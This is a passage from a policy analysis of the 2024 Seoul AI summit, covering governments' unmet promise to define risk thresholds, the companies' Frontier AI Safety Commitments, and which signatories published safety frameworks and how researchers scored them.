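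Before the final version was released, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January and noted that thresholds were "entirely absent", with no plan to develop them later. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft a wasted opportunity. The final version kept the safety passage unchanged.

Twenty-one of the 27 countries that had agreed to the Seoul text, including South Korea, signed the one in Paris, as did the EU. The United States and Britain did not, but nothing suggests that they refused because they wanted thresholds. Twycross (2025), a British minister, later told a member of the House of Lords that the government thought the Paris text lacked enough practical clarity on global governance.

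The change of host probably explains more than the technical difficulties do. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, France wanted a summit about adopting AI, and President Macron wanted to convey optimism rather than focus on risk management. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". She had also said that the summit should produce concrete actions instead of more voluntary commitments, and Özcan thought thresholds would serve that aim well. The French organisers could have reported slow progress and set a new date without a breakthrough in measurement.

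### Whether anyone took up the task later

Schuett and colleagues published their full results in August 2025, six months after the deadline. They concluded that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. A month earlier, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) had described defining thresholds and agreeing on how to respond to them as a key next step for the summit series. The paper compares the Seoul agreements to the first safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which seems generous because governments had not yet defined the risks they meant to prevent.

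In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* quoted the Seoul goal and found that no one had published a universally accepted set of thresholds to meet it. It recommended combining several kinds of evaluation, starting from an analysis of the thresholds that companies have published.

India hosted the next summit later that winter, but there is little evidence that governments revived the promise there. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, from September 2026, traces efforts to set thresholds from the Seoul texts to the companies' safety frameworks and then to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign for clear and verifiable limits. Any thresholds that governments agreed on in India would belong in that history, so their absence is good, though indirect, evidence that there were none. Existing thresholds are largely qualitative, and most come from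 companies. Some governments have since passed laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, but such laws can let developers choose their own thresholds.

### Why China did not sign

China sent a delegation to the ministers' session and took part in the discussion on safety, but did not sign the statement. In its press release, Britain acknowledged China's presence and looked forward to "continued engagement", but gave no reason for the missing signature. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent also reported that China had not signed, without explaining why.

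China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration before Seoul and the Paris statement afterwards, so a general reluctance to sign AI statements can't explain why it didn't sign this one. Its exclusion from the leaders' session may have mattered, because the ministers described their text as building on that session's priorities, though most of the signatories had not been in that session either. China may also have disliked the plan for thresholds, which neither of the other two texts contained. Without a statement from the Chinese government, these explanations are guesswork.

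*Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the signatories of most of the summit's texts as generally "Western-allied democracies". Even if the signatories had agreed on thresholds, Chinese developers would have been under no government obligation to respect them.

### Korea's low-power chips

The clause on low-power AI chips has a clear Korean history. When Lee Jong-ho promoted the chips at Bletchley, many delegates responded with "significant interest and support", according to an account posted by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Six months later, in paragraph 2.4 of the Seoul text, the ministers encouraged companies to make AI more resource-efficient and gave two examples, "applying low-power AI chips" and running environmentally friendly data centres.

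Lee returned to low-power AI chips in his closing remarks, promising to share successful cases. He did not mention risk thresholds in the remarks that the British government published, while Donelan made them her main point. The Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily likewise put the chips in its headline, *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*, and left thresholds out of its list of what the ministers had agreed.

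The clause doesn't require anyone to buy or build anything, and it is hard to show that it changed any company's plans. The next hosts also gave Korea little credit for raising the subject. In Paris, the signatories wrote that they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", although energy use had been on the ministers' programme in Seoul.

### Who was behind the text

Korea probably proposed the chip clause, given Lee's campaign at Bletchley. I found no comparable evidence of who proposed the thresholds, and neither host has published a dated proposal. Britain is more likely than Korea to have proposed them, since it had pressed companies for safety policies before Bletchley and Donelan claimed "the leading role" for her country in taking the discussions forward.

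The statement's drafters remain anonymous. The ministers commended the co-chairs jointly for their work on "safety, and sustainability and resilience", so the text doesn't show whether Britain and Korea wrote separate halves. Lee and Donelan ran the session together at a Korean research institute.

The OECD and the British institute carried out what follow-up there was on thresholds. Korea's visible part in it was small. The survey's organisers invited researchers from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, among other institutions.

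## What the companies promised: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The companies made their promise a day before the ministers made theirs, and it was much easier to check. Sixteen named developers each said they would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025, just under nine months later.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are only about a thousand words long. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework is the only item with a deadline, and the companies were to use it to show how they had met their other commitments.

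### The eight commitments

The companies accepted eight numbered commitments, arranged under three outcomes. Commitments I to V concern managing risk, VI concerns accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII concern openness to outsiders.

- I: Assess the risks of a model throughout its life. Companies must do this before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, how people will use or misuse it, and how well its safeguards work.
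- II: Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close each model comes to them. Companies should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
- III: Explain how they will choose and apply mitigations. The pledge gives two examples, changing how a system behaves and protecting the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.
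- IV: Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. Companies may continue only if they judge that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after mitigations, will stay below it. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve this, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
- V: Keep investing in the ability to do all of this, and take account of new standards and science.
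- VI: Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the first five commitments, and keep reviewing the internal rules.
- VII: Tell the public how they are carrying out the first six, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as their home government, meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters.
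- VIII: Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the safety framework and the company's adherence to it.

The companies also reaffirmed a list of current good practices, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. Most of the list was old. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which the UK government published just before the Bletchley summit, describes six practices that many leading companies had already accepted in July 2023, and all six are in the Seoul pledge. The system of thresholds in commitments I to IV was new for most of the signatories.

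### One model, from first test to final decision

Suppose a company is training a model that might help a group with no state behind it to make a biological weapon.

Under commitment I, the company tests how much help the model would give. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of three companies' policies, describes one example, OpenAI's tests of o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024. OpenAI wrote questions with biology experts and compared the models' long answers with those of experts. It also looked at how useful experts found the models and how well the models could automate laboratory work. The company in our example should also consider who will have access to its model and whether users could get around its safeguards.

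Commitment II has the company set thresholds to compare these results with. By November 2024, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. OpenAI's "high" level included a model whose "meaningfully improved assistance" would enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a biological threat. Google DeepMind's was a model that would significantly enable a non-expert to develop a known threat, compared with other means. These thresholds are similar, but "significantly" is as vague as the ministers' "meaningfully assist", so two companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

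If the model has crossed the threshold, the company applies the mitigations it planned under commitment III. It might screen users' requests, limit access, or train the model to refuse certain requests. It also has to protect the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without the company's filters. Anthropic's policy required protection against both misuse and theft by non-state groups at this point.

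Under commitment IV, the company then judges the remaining risk. If it is low enough, the company can release the model. If not, it can add safeguards and test again, or hold the model back. OpenAI's framework at the time rated risks from low to critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after mitigations was medium or lower. It could keep developing a model still rated high, but not one still rated critical. The two o1 models were rated medium, partly because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, so OpenAI's rule allowed it to release them.

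Companies can therefore still release a model that crosses a threshold. They promised to stop only if mitigations cannot reduce the risk enough.

The wording also causes a small logical problem, because companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, but commitment IV requires them to keep residual *risks* below those thresholds. A filter can make a capable model less dangerous to release without changing what the underlying model can do, so a company that uses capability thresholds has to decide separately how much risk is acceptable once its safeguards are in place.

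### Where the wording leaves room

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the pledge, qualifying risk assessment before and during training, the use of evaluation results, the home government's input on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details. The companies did not agree on anyone else to decide what is appropriate, so in practice each decides for itself.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggested a fuller promise. Before a large training run, a company could disclose the expected dates, the computing power, the kind of data, the capabilities it expects and how many weeks outside testers will have. Belfield thought the burden would be small because a company already needs this information to plan the run. But the pledge doesn't specifically require any of it, and a signatory could argue that disclosing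 it before training was not appropriate.

The exception for commercial secrets is just as flexible. Companies may withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm from publishing it would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". This at least requires them to consider the public interest, but they make the judgment themselves, and outsiders cannot easily check it without seeing what was withheld. Belfield pointed out that companies may regard training dates and computing power as sensitive because competitors could use them to guess release plans and costs. Companies have often said their training data is sensitive too.

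The judgement of residual risk matters most because it determines whether a model is released. Under commitment IV, a company may proceed "only if they assess" that the risk will stay below the threshold, where "they" refers to the company itself. Its staff may know the model best, but the company loses money if they decide against release. The pledge does not require an outside body to agree with the assessment.

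Some of the safeguards against self-serving thresholds are also optional. The companies said they *will* set thresholds, but they said only that these *should* be based on input from trusted actors and come with an explanation and examples. Tech Monitor noted that the thresholds had no common, precise definition. In a statement released with the pledge, Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, said that thresholds needed to be interoperable across companies and countries, which the signatories did not promise.

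Commitment VIII is weaker still. A company that involves no outsiders at all could keep it by saying so.

Companies' approaches to all eight commitments "may evolve", provided the companies publish updates and give reasons. There is a good case for this clause, since methods for testing dangerous capabilities were immature in 2024 and fixed rules might have locked in poor tests. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said she particularly welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. But the pledge sets no minimum standard for updates, so a company could raise a threshold just as its newest model approached it, publish its reasons and still comply.

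The pledge also covers only frontier AI, so a developer some way behind the leaders could reasonably claim that none of its models qualify, even if they are dangerous.

The pledge doesn't mention internal deployment, when a company uses a model for its own work without releasing it, and this omission looks more serious in hindsight. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum when the pledge came out, regretted the omission and suggested that a lot of the risk might come from companies using AI internally to develop more AI. Commitment I covers the whole life of a model, so a careful company could still include internal use. The British government had already warned in its October 2023 paper that a high-risk system could cause harm during internal deployment.

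### Who signed

The UK government announced the 16 original signatories on the summit's first day in a press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). It added four more on 7 February 2025. The government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records the update, and MLex (2025) identified the new signatories.

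| Region | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (United States); Cohere (Canada) | Magic, NVIDIA (United States) |
| Europe | Mistral AI (France) | None |
| Middle East | G42, Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) | None |
| Asia | Naver, Samsung Electronics (South Korea); Zhipu.ai (China) | MiniMax, 01.AI (China) |

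Nine of the original 16 signatories were American. Britain, the co-host, was home to none of them, unless you count Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. Nationality matters here because the companies promised to share information with their home governments, and for most of them that government was neither South Korea's nor Britain's.

Of the four companies that joined later, Magic builds models that write code, NVIDIA mainly designs the chips that other companies use to train and run AI, MiniMax makes language models and character-based chatbots, and 01.AI specialises in open-source language models. Magic had already published its own policy to test frontier coding models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them.

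### Why people noticed Zhipu

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in May 2024. Its backers included Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi, according to The Hindu. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) ranked it third by market share among Chinese companies selling language models to businesses.

A Chinese developer accepted the same conditions for stopping work on a model as OpenAI and Google did, although the Chinese government did not sign the Ministerial Statement the next day. Companies, like governments, are reluctant to accept strict limits that their rivals can ignore, so even one Chinese signature had some value.

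Only one Chinese company signed. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, called the absence of the others "a substantial limitation". He also reported that the pledge's creators had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that those that didn't sign were not necessarily uninterested.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a similar domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Singer found some identical language in the two documents and thought the Seoul pledge had directly inspired the Chinese one. If so, this is one of the Seoul pledge's clearer effects beyond its signatories. The Chinese pledge has more on data security and open-source models, while the Seoul pledge is built around thresholds that companies should not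 cross. Singer suggested that such limits may have looked too restrictive to a government trying to show that it welcomed AI.

### Where the ideas came from

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. A month later, the British government's paper on emerging processes set out a very similar approach called "responsible capability scaling". British officials said they had drawn the paper's ideas from companies, academics, research institutes and civil society.

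Much of the Seoul pledge follows that paper closely:

| What the British government suggested in October 2023 | What the companies promised in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before developing and before releasing a model, and keep monitoring | I: Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Set thresholds so specific that different observers would agree on whether a model had met them | II: Set thresholds; it "should be possible" to assess whether a model has breached them |
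| Commit to specific mitigations at each threshold, then assess the residual risk | III and IV: Explain how the company will choose mitigations, then judge the residual risk |
| Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold without the agreed mitigations | IV: Do not develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold |
| Tell the government when a model meets a threshold, and again before release | VII: Share details withheld from the public with trusted actors, "as appropriate" |
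| Combine internal accountability with outside verification, such as independent audits | VI and VIII: Assign responsibility internally; explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" |

The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised less than the British government had suggested on almost every point. The main exception is the fourth row, where the British paper suggested preparing for a pause and the companies said they would stop. But the British paper was a list of options and did not recommend any particular combination.

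Two more frameworks came out between Anthropic's policy and the summit. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Makanju said the Seoul pledge would encourage other companies to adopt similar practices. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened. So when the three companies signed, each already had a version of what it was promising. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the three policies with commitments I to IV and treats them as the only detailed ones that signatories had at the time of the summit.

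The pledge should not be credited with those three frameworks. Any effect it had would be on the other 13 original signatories and the four that joined later. Most of these 17 companies had never written the kind of document it required. Several had published policies before Bletchley, but those were broader and did not set out a full system of thresholds.

### Who wrote the pledge

Korea's role in drafting the commitments is undocumented. No participant appears to have published an account of who wrote the text or negotiated it with the companies, and Singer does not name the "creators" who contacted Chinese firms.

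The official statements reveal little about who did what. The British press release says that Britain and South Korea "secured" the commitments, while Lee Jong-ho, the Korean science minister, describes them in the same release as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two governments. Several signatories thanked the two governments together, as is customary.

The indirect evidence points to Britain. Its October 2023 paper already contained most of the content, and Britain promoted the result harder than Korea did. The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024), written by a reporter who was in Seoul, called the pledge "the big ticket" for the British, who offered journalists an interview with their technology secretary alongside it. The Korean delegation had a separate company pledge to promote, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Korean officials may have recruited Naver and Samsung,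 the two Korean signatories, but this too is a guess.

The companies presumably had a say as well, since they had to agree to the text. The phrases that give them discretion are the kind a company's lawyers would ask for, though a government official who wanted 16 signatures might have offered that wording without being asked.

### Critics and the government's reply

The pledge has no inspector, no penalty and no procedure for complaints. The Guardian concluded that none of the summit's agreements was enforceable, or even detailed enough to show whether someone was trying to follow it. The second criticism is too harsh on the companies' pledge, since anyone can see whether a company has published a framework and whether it contains thresholds. It is much harder to tell whether the thresholds are sensible or whether the company follows them.

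Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Computer Weekly that companies in a voluntary system "have all the leverage, because they can simply decide to walk away". He compared AI with medicines, where drug companies contribute to the testing rules but a regulator can keep a product off the market. Davies wanted governments to take similar powers before they negotiated standards, because otherwise they might inherit rules that the industry had largely written for itself. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, called self-regulation a classic way for powerful industries to avoid binding rules.

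Others doubted the companies meant it. Jamie Moles, of the cyber security firm ExtraHop, pointed out that OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term AI risks. He wanted companies to show specific cases in which they had slowed or stopped development. But he did not want politicians to take over, because he thought they understood the long-term problems too poorly to regulate them.

The Bletchley plan for testing models before release was a recent precedent. In late April 2024, less than a month before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that three of the four major developers involved had yet to give Britain's AI safety institute the access they had promised. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A UK government spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves",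 calling them a historic first that set a precedent for global standards. The spokesperson gave no date for mandatory rules and did not address the missing access.

Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the pledge to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Once a company has published a threshold, journalists, researchers and its own employees can check whether the company respects it, and legislators have something concrete to turn into law. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said it would "obviously" have to be accompanied by regulation. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, also saw it as a foundation for domestic rules.

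This defence depends on people reading the frameworks. The Effective Altruism Forum commentary rated the pledge above almost any other promise the companies could have made, short of adopting a specific policy. But its author thought hardly anyone paid attention to what was in the existing frameworks or whether companies were following them. The author warned that if a company published a basically meaningless framework, "people might not notice".

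## Which companies published safety frameworks, and how strong they were

By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Commitments had published a safety framework, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has a stake in the subject because it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, but anyone can check its list against the companies' own websites.

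The last four rows below are for the companies that joined the pledge after the Seoul summit.

| Company | Framework before the Seoul summit | Framework by the February 2025 deadline, or later | Latest position, with date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Published, most recently as version 3.4 (May 2026 or later) |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Published and updated (June 2026) |
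| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Published and updated (June 2026) |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| G42 | No | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| Meta | No | Yes | Published and updated (June 2026) |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| Naver | No | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| xAI | No | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Published and updated (June 2026) |
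| IBM | No | No, only a summary of its existing AI governance | No framework for severe risks (December 2025) |
| Samsung Electronics | No | No, only a framework for on-device AI | No framework for severe risks (December 2025) |
| Inflection AI | No | No | None (December 2025) |
| Mistral AI | No | No | None (June 2026) |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | No | None (December 2025) |
| Zhipu | No | No | None (June 2026) |
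| Magic | No | Yes, before it signed | Published (December 2025) |
| NVIDIA | No | By March 2025 | Published (December 2025) |
| MiniMax | No | No | None (December 2025) |
| 01.AI | No | No | None (December 2025) |

The latest evidence for 13 of the companies is from December 2025, so some may have published or changed a framework since. Anthropic's version number comes from METR's *Published company policies*, which dates the previous version to May 2026.

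Nine of the original 16 signatories had a finished framework at about the time of the deadline, and xAI had a draft. NVIDIA's status is less clear because it joined the pledge only days before the summit. The March 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven published frameworks, not including NVIDIA's, but METR included it in a survey dated the same month.

Whether IBM and Samsung kept their pledge depends on how strictly one reads it. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them in a footnote as companies that had published "similar documents" in response to the pledge. In its later list, METR placed them below the companies with frameworks and noted that IBM's summary did not amount to a framework for severe risks. The later list is closer to the wording of the pledge, which was for a framework "focused on severe risks".

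The Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged the signatories more harshly. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reproduces the group's press release, dated nine days after the deadline. The group concluded that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Meta had published a framework by then, so the group was judging the frameworks' content as well as whether they existed.

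### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR has surveyed the frameworks three times in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found three frameworks in August 2024, twelve in March 2025, and still twelve in December 2025.

METR checks whether each framework includes certain elements. Between the last two editions, the counts out of twelve changed only slightly:

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
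|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards for deployed models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 | 12 |

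The core of the pledge was a promise to set thresholds and to stop if mitigations fell short. Going by the company names in the December edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only six frameworks had capability thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and xAI had thresholds and conditions for halting deployment but not development.

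This comparison is a little unfair to some companies, since the pledge did not require thresholds to be about capabilities. But it is also generous, because METR records only that an element is present. A vague sentence about halting development can count as much as a detailed procedure.

The frameworks also cover different dangers. Most deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere's is mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Most of these harms are much smaller in scale than those the pledge was about.

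Cohere justified leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI by arguing that studies of how likely such capabilities are to emerge and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". That description is fair, but the companies had promised to plan for severe risks before anyone had good data on them, and by Cohere's reasoning a company could wait for that data.

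Microsoft made a related argument for describing its thresholds in words rather than numbers. It wrote that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing.

### Did the pledge cause the frameworks?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks, so the test of the commitments is what the other 13 original signatories did. Seven of them later published frameworks that METR counts: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Two published something else, and four published nothing.

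Every company on METR's list signed the pledge, while Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework. This contrast is weak evidence that the pledge led companies to publish, because Alibaba and DeepSeek are both Chinese, and none of the three Chinese signatories published a framework either.

Self-selection is also a problem, because a company that already intends to write a framework gives up little by promising to do so. Magic, the clearest example, published its policy before signing the pledge.

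Timing is better evidence, because METR's count rose from three to twelve in the seven months around the deadline and then stopped rising. If companies had been adopting a good practice at their own pace, a few more would probably have published during the rest of 2025. Some file names in METR's March 2025 edition also suggest a rush. Cohere's includes "february-2025", and Amazon's includes what appear to be two dates, 7 and 9 February, the second of which was the day before the summit opened.

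The same evidence shows that the pledge had little effect on companies that missed the February 2025 deadline. They faced no new deadline and no penalty, and METR recorded no further signatories publishing a framework later that year.

#### Expected regulation

Companies may have written frameworks because they expected laws to require them. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both now refer to such documents. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it.

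Legislation explains the later revisions better than it explains the first wave of frameworks. California passed its law after the twelve frameworks had appeared, and the EU's obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, six months after the French summit. Large companies prepare for laws well in advance, so the EU's rules may have encouraged some of them to start writing, but they don't explain why so many finished in February 2025.

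By 2026, regulation had become a more likely motive for publishing frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, but still had no public framework in June 2026. Under the Code, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Mistral could therefore have given regulators a framework without publishing it, which would not satisfy the Seoul pledge.

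#### Peers, customers and investors

Peer pressure probably mattered too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had six members in this period: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six published frameworks, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. But the members are large, well-funded American companies with reputations to protect, so they might have published without that pressure.

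The pledge's effect is also hard to separate from that of peer pressure, because competing companies were asked to make the same public promise with a common deadline. The later frameworks share many components with the first three, which is consistent with companies copying each other.

There is less evidence that customers or investors influenced the frameworks. METR notes that Cohere's framework focuses on risks to the businesses that use its models, which suggests that Cohere wrote it partly for them. There is no clear sign that investors demanded any of these documents, though they might also want to know how a company handles severe risks.

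The pledge probably determined when most of the seven companies published. Smaller developers such as Cohere, G42 and Naver might not have published at all without it. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had stronger reasons of their own and might well have written something similar within a year or two even without it.

### How researchers scored the frameworks

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their benchmark was an earlier proposal, partly by SaferAI, that adapts risk management from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

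The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds out what could go wrong, including dangers it has not thought of before, and how it traces the steps from a model's capabilities to actual harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** is about how much risk the company will accept, and what measurements would show that it is getting close to that limit.
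- **Risk treatment** includes security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and checks that all of these work.
- **Risk governance** deals with who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results.

One criterion is that a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from biological weapons. The company could describe a scenario instead of giving a number.

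A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Within each group of criteria, the researchers gave more weight to those they thought most important.

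One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more then checked the results for consistency. The researchers scored each of the twelve companies on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores, and published their reasons for each one.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
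| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
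| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The three companies that had policies before the summit scored an average of 29%. The other nine, whose frameworks the pledge may have prompted, averaged 16%, about half as much. The early companies also had more time to revise their frameworks, but Google DeepMind, one of the three, still scored slightly below Meta and G42, which both started later.

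G42 came third, but SaferAI had helped it write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. A company advised by an organisation is likely to do well on that organisation's criteria, even if the scoring is honest.

### Where the frameworks were strong and weak

The frameworks did best on how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this, and several set clear criteria and named the people who make the decision.

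The companies did much worse at looking for unknown risks. Nine scored zero for committing to identify them, and the other three scored 10% or less. The frameworks concentrate on a few known risks, usually two to four. This is understandable in a new field, but a company that tests only for those could miss a new risk until it causes harm.

No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying what would count, so outsiders can't tell when a company has reached the point at which it promised to stop. The ministers had the same difficulty defining their own thresholds.

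Plans for preventing loss of control were also weak. OpenAI had the highest score, at 30%, and nine companies scored 10% or less. Most described research they hoped to do rather than measures they would have ready.

Internal oversight was uneven. Only Anthropic had a senior risk officer whose role it described in detail, and seven companies did not provide for internal audits. All twelve scored zero on whether they promised that outside evaluators could write their reports without interference.

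Companies with less advanced models sometimes had the best practices. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading group of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest. G42, for example, had a dedicated risk committee and promised annual external audits.

### What the 54% figure means

Stelling and colleagues calculated the 54% score, which no company received, by taking the highest score any company got on each criterion and combining these using the same weights as before. In governance, for instance, an imaginary company could have G42's risk committee, OpenAI's safety advisory group and Anthropic's system for reporting concerns anonymously, each of which scored 90%.

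The result is three times the median of 18% and 20 percentage points above the highest-scoring real company. At least one company had already made each of these promises, so the others can't easily claim that the promises are impossible.

The argument is strongest for governance, where the best practices combined scored 75% and the median was only 20%. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and auditors, so an AI company can appoint them without a scientific breakthrough. In risk analysis, the best practices combined scored only 39%, and the methods needed for a high score may not exist yet.

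The 54% figure has some weaknesses. Taking the highest of twelve scores, each partly a matter of judgement, tends to select scores that were slightly too generous. It is also unclear whether practices that suit one company would work together at another. A company with less advanced models can make ambitious promises more easily, because it is less likely to have to act on them soon.

### What a low score shows

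A signatory could keep every Seoul commitment and still score badly, because many of the 65 criteria go well beyond what the companies promised. For example, signatories did not pledge to have a senior risk officer or an internal auditor.

A low score also doesn't prove that a company's models are dangerous. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company would lose marks for leaving good safety practices out of its framework. They also deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, taken from industries that have had decades to improve. But a low score does show that outsiders can't learn much from the framework about what the company will do, which is a serious fault in a document meant to make the company accountable.

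High scores should also be read with caution, because the researchers checked whether a framework included a process, not whether the process was good. A company could earn marks for setting a clear threshold even if it was far too high.

Companies also don't always follow their frameworks. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Grok 4 also exceeded cyber capability thresholds in xAI's February draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August.

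That last change raises a question about compliance with the pledge, since the text in AGORA shows that signatories had to explain such changes publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that both xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification. xAI replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" share information with outside testers. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a model's ability to double the pace of AI progress, and its new version dropped that number. If the companies gave no reasons elsewhere, they appear to have broken their promise to explain such changes. Anthropic, by contrast, published long explanations in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

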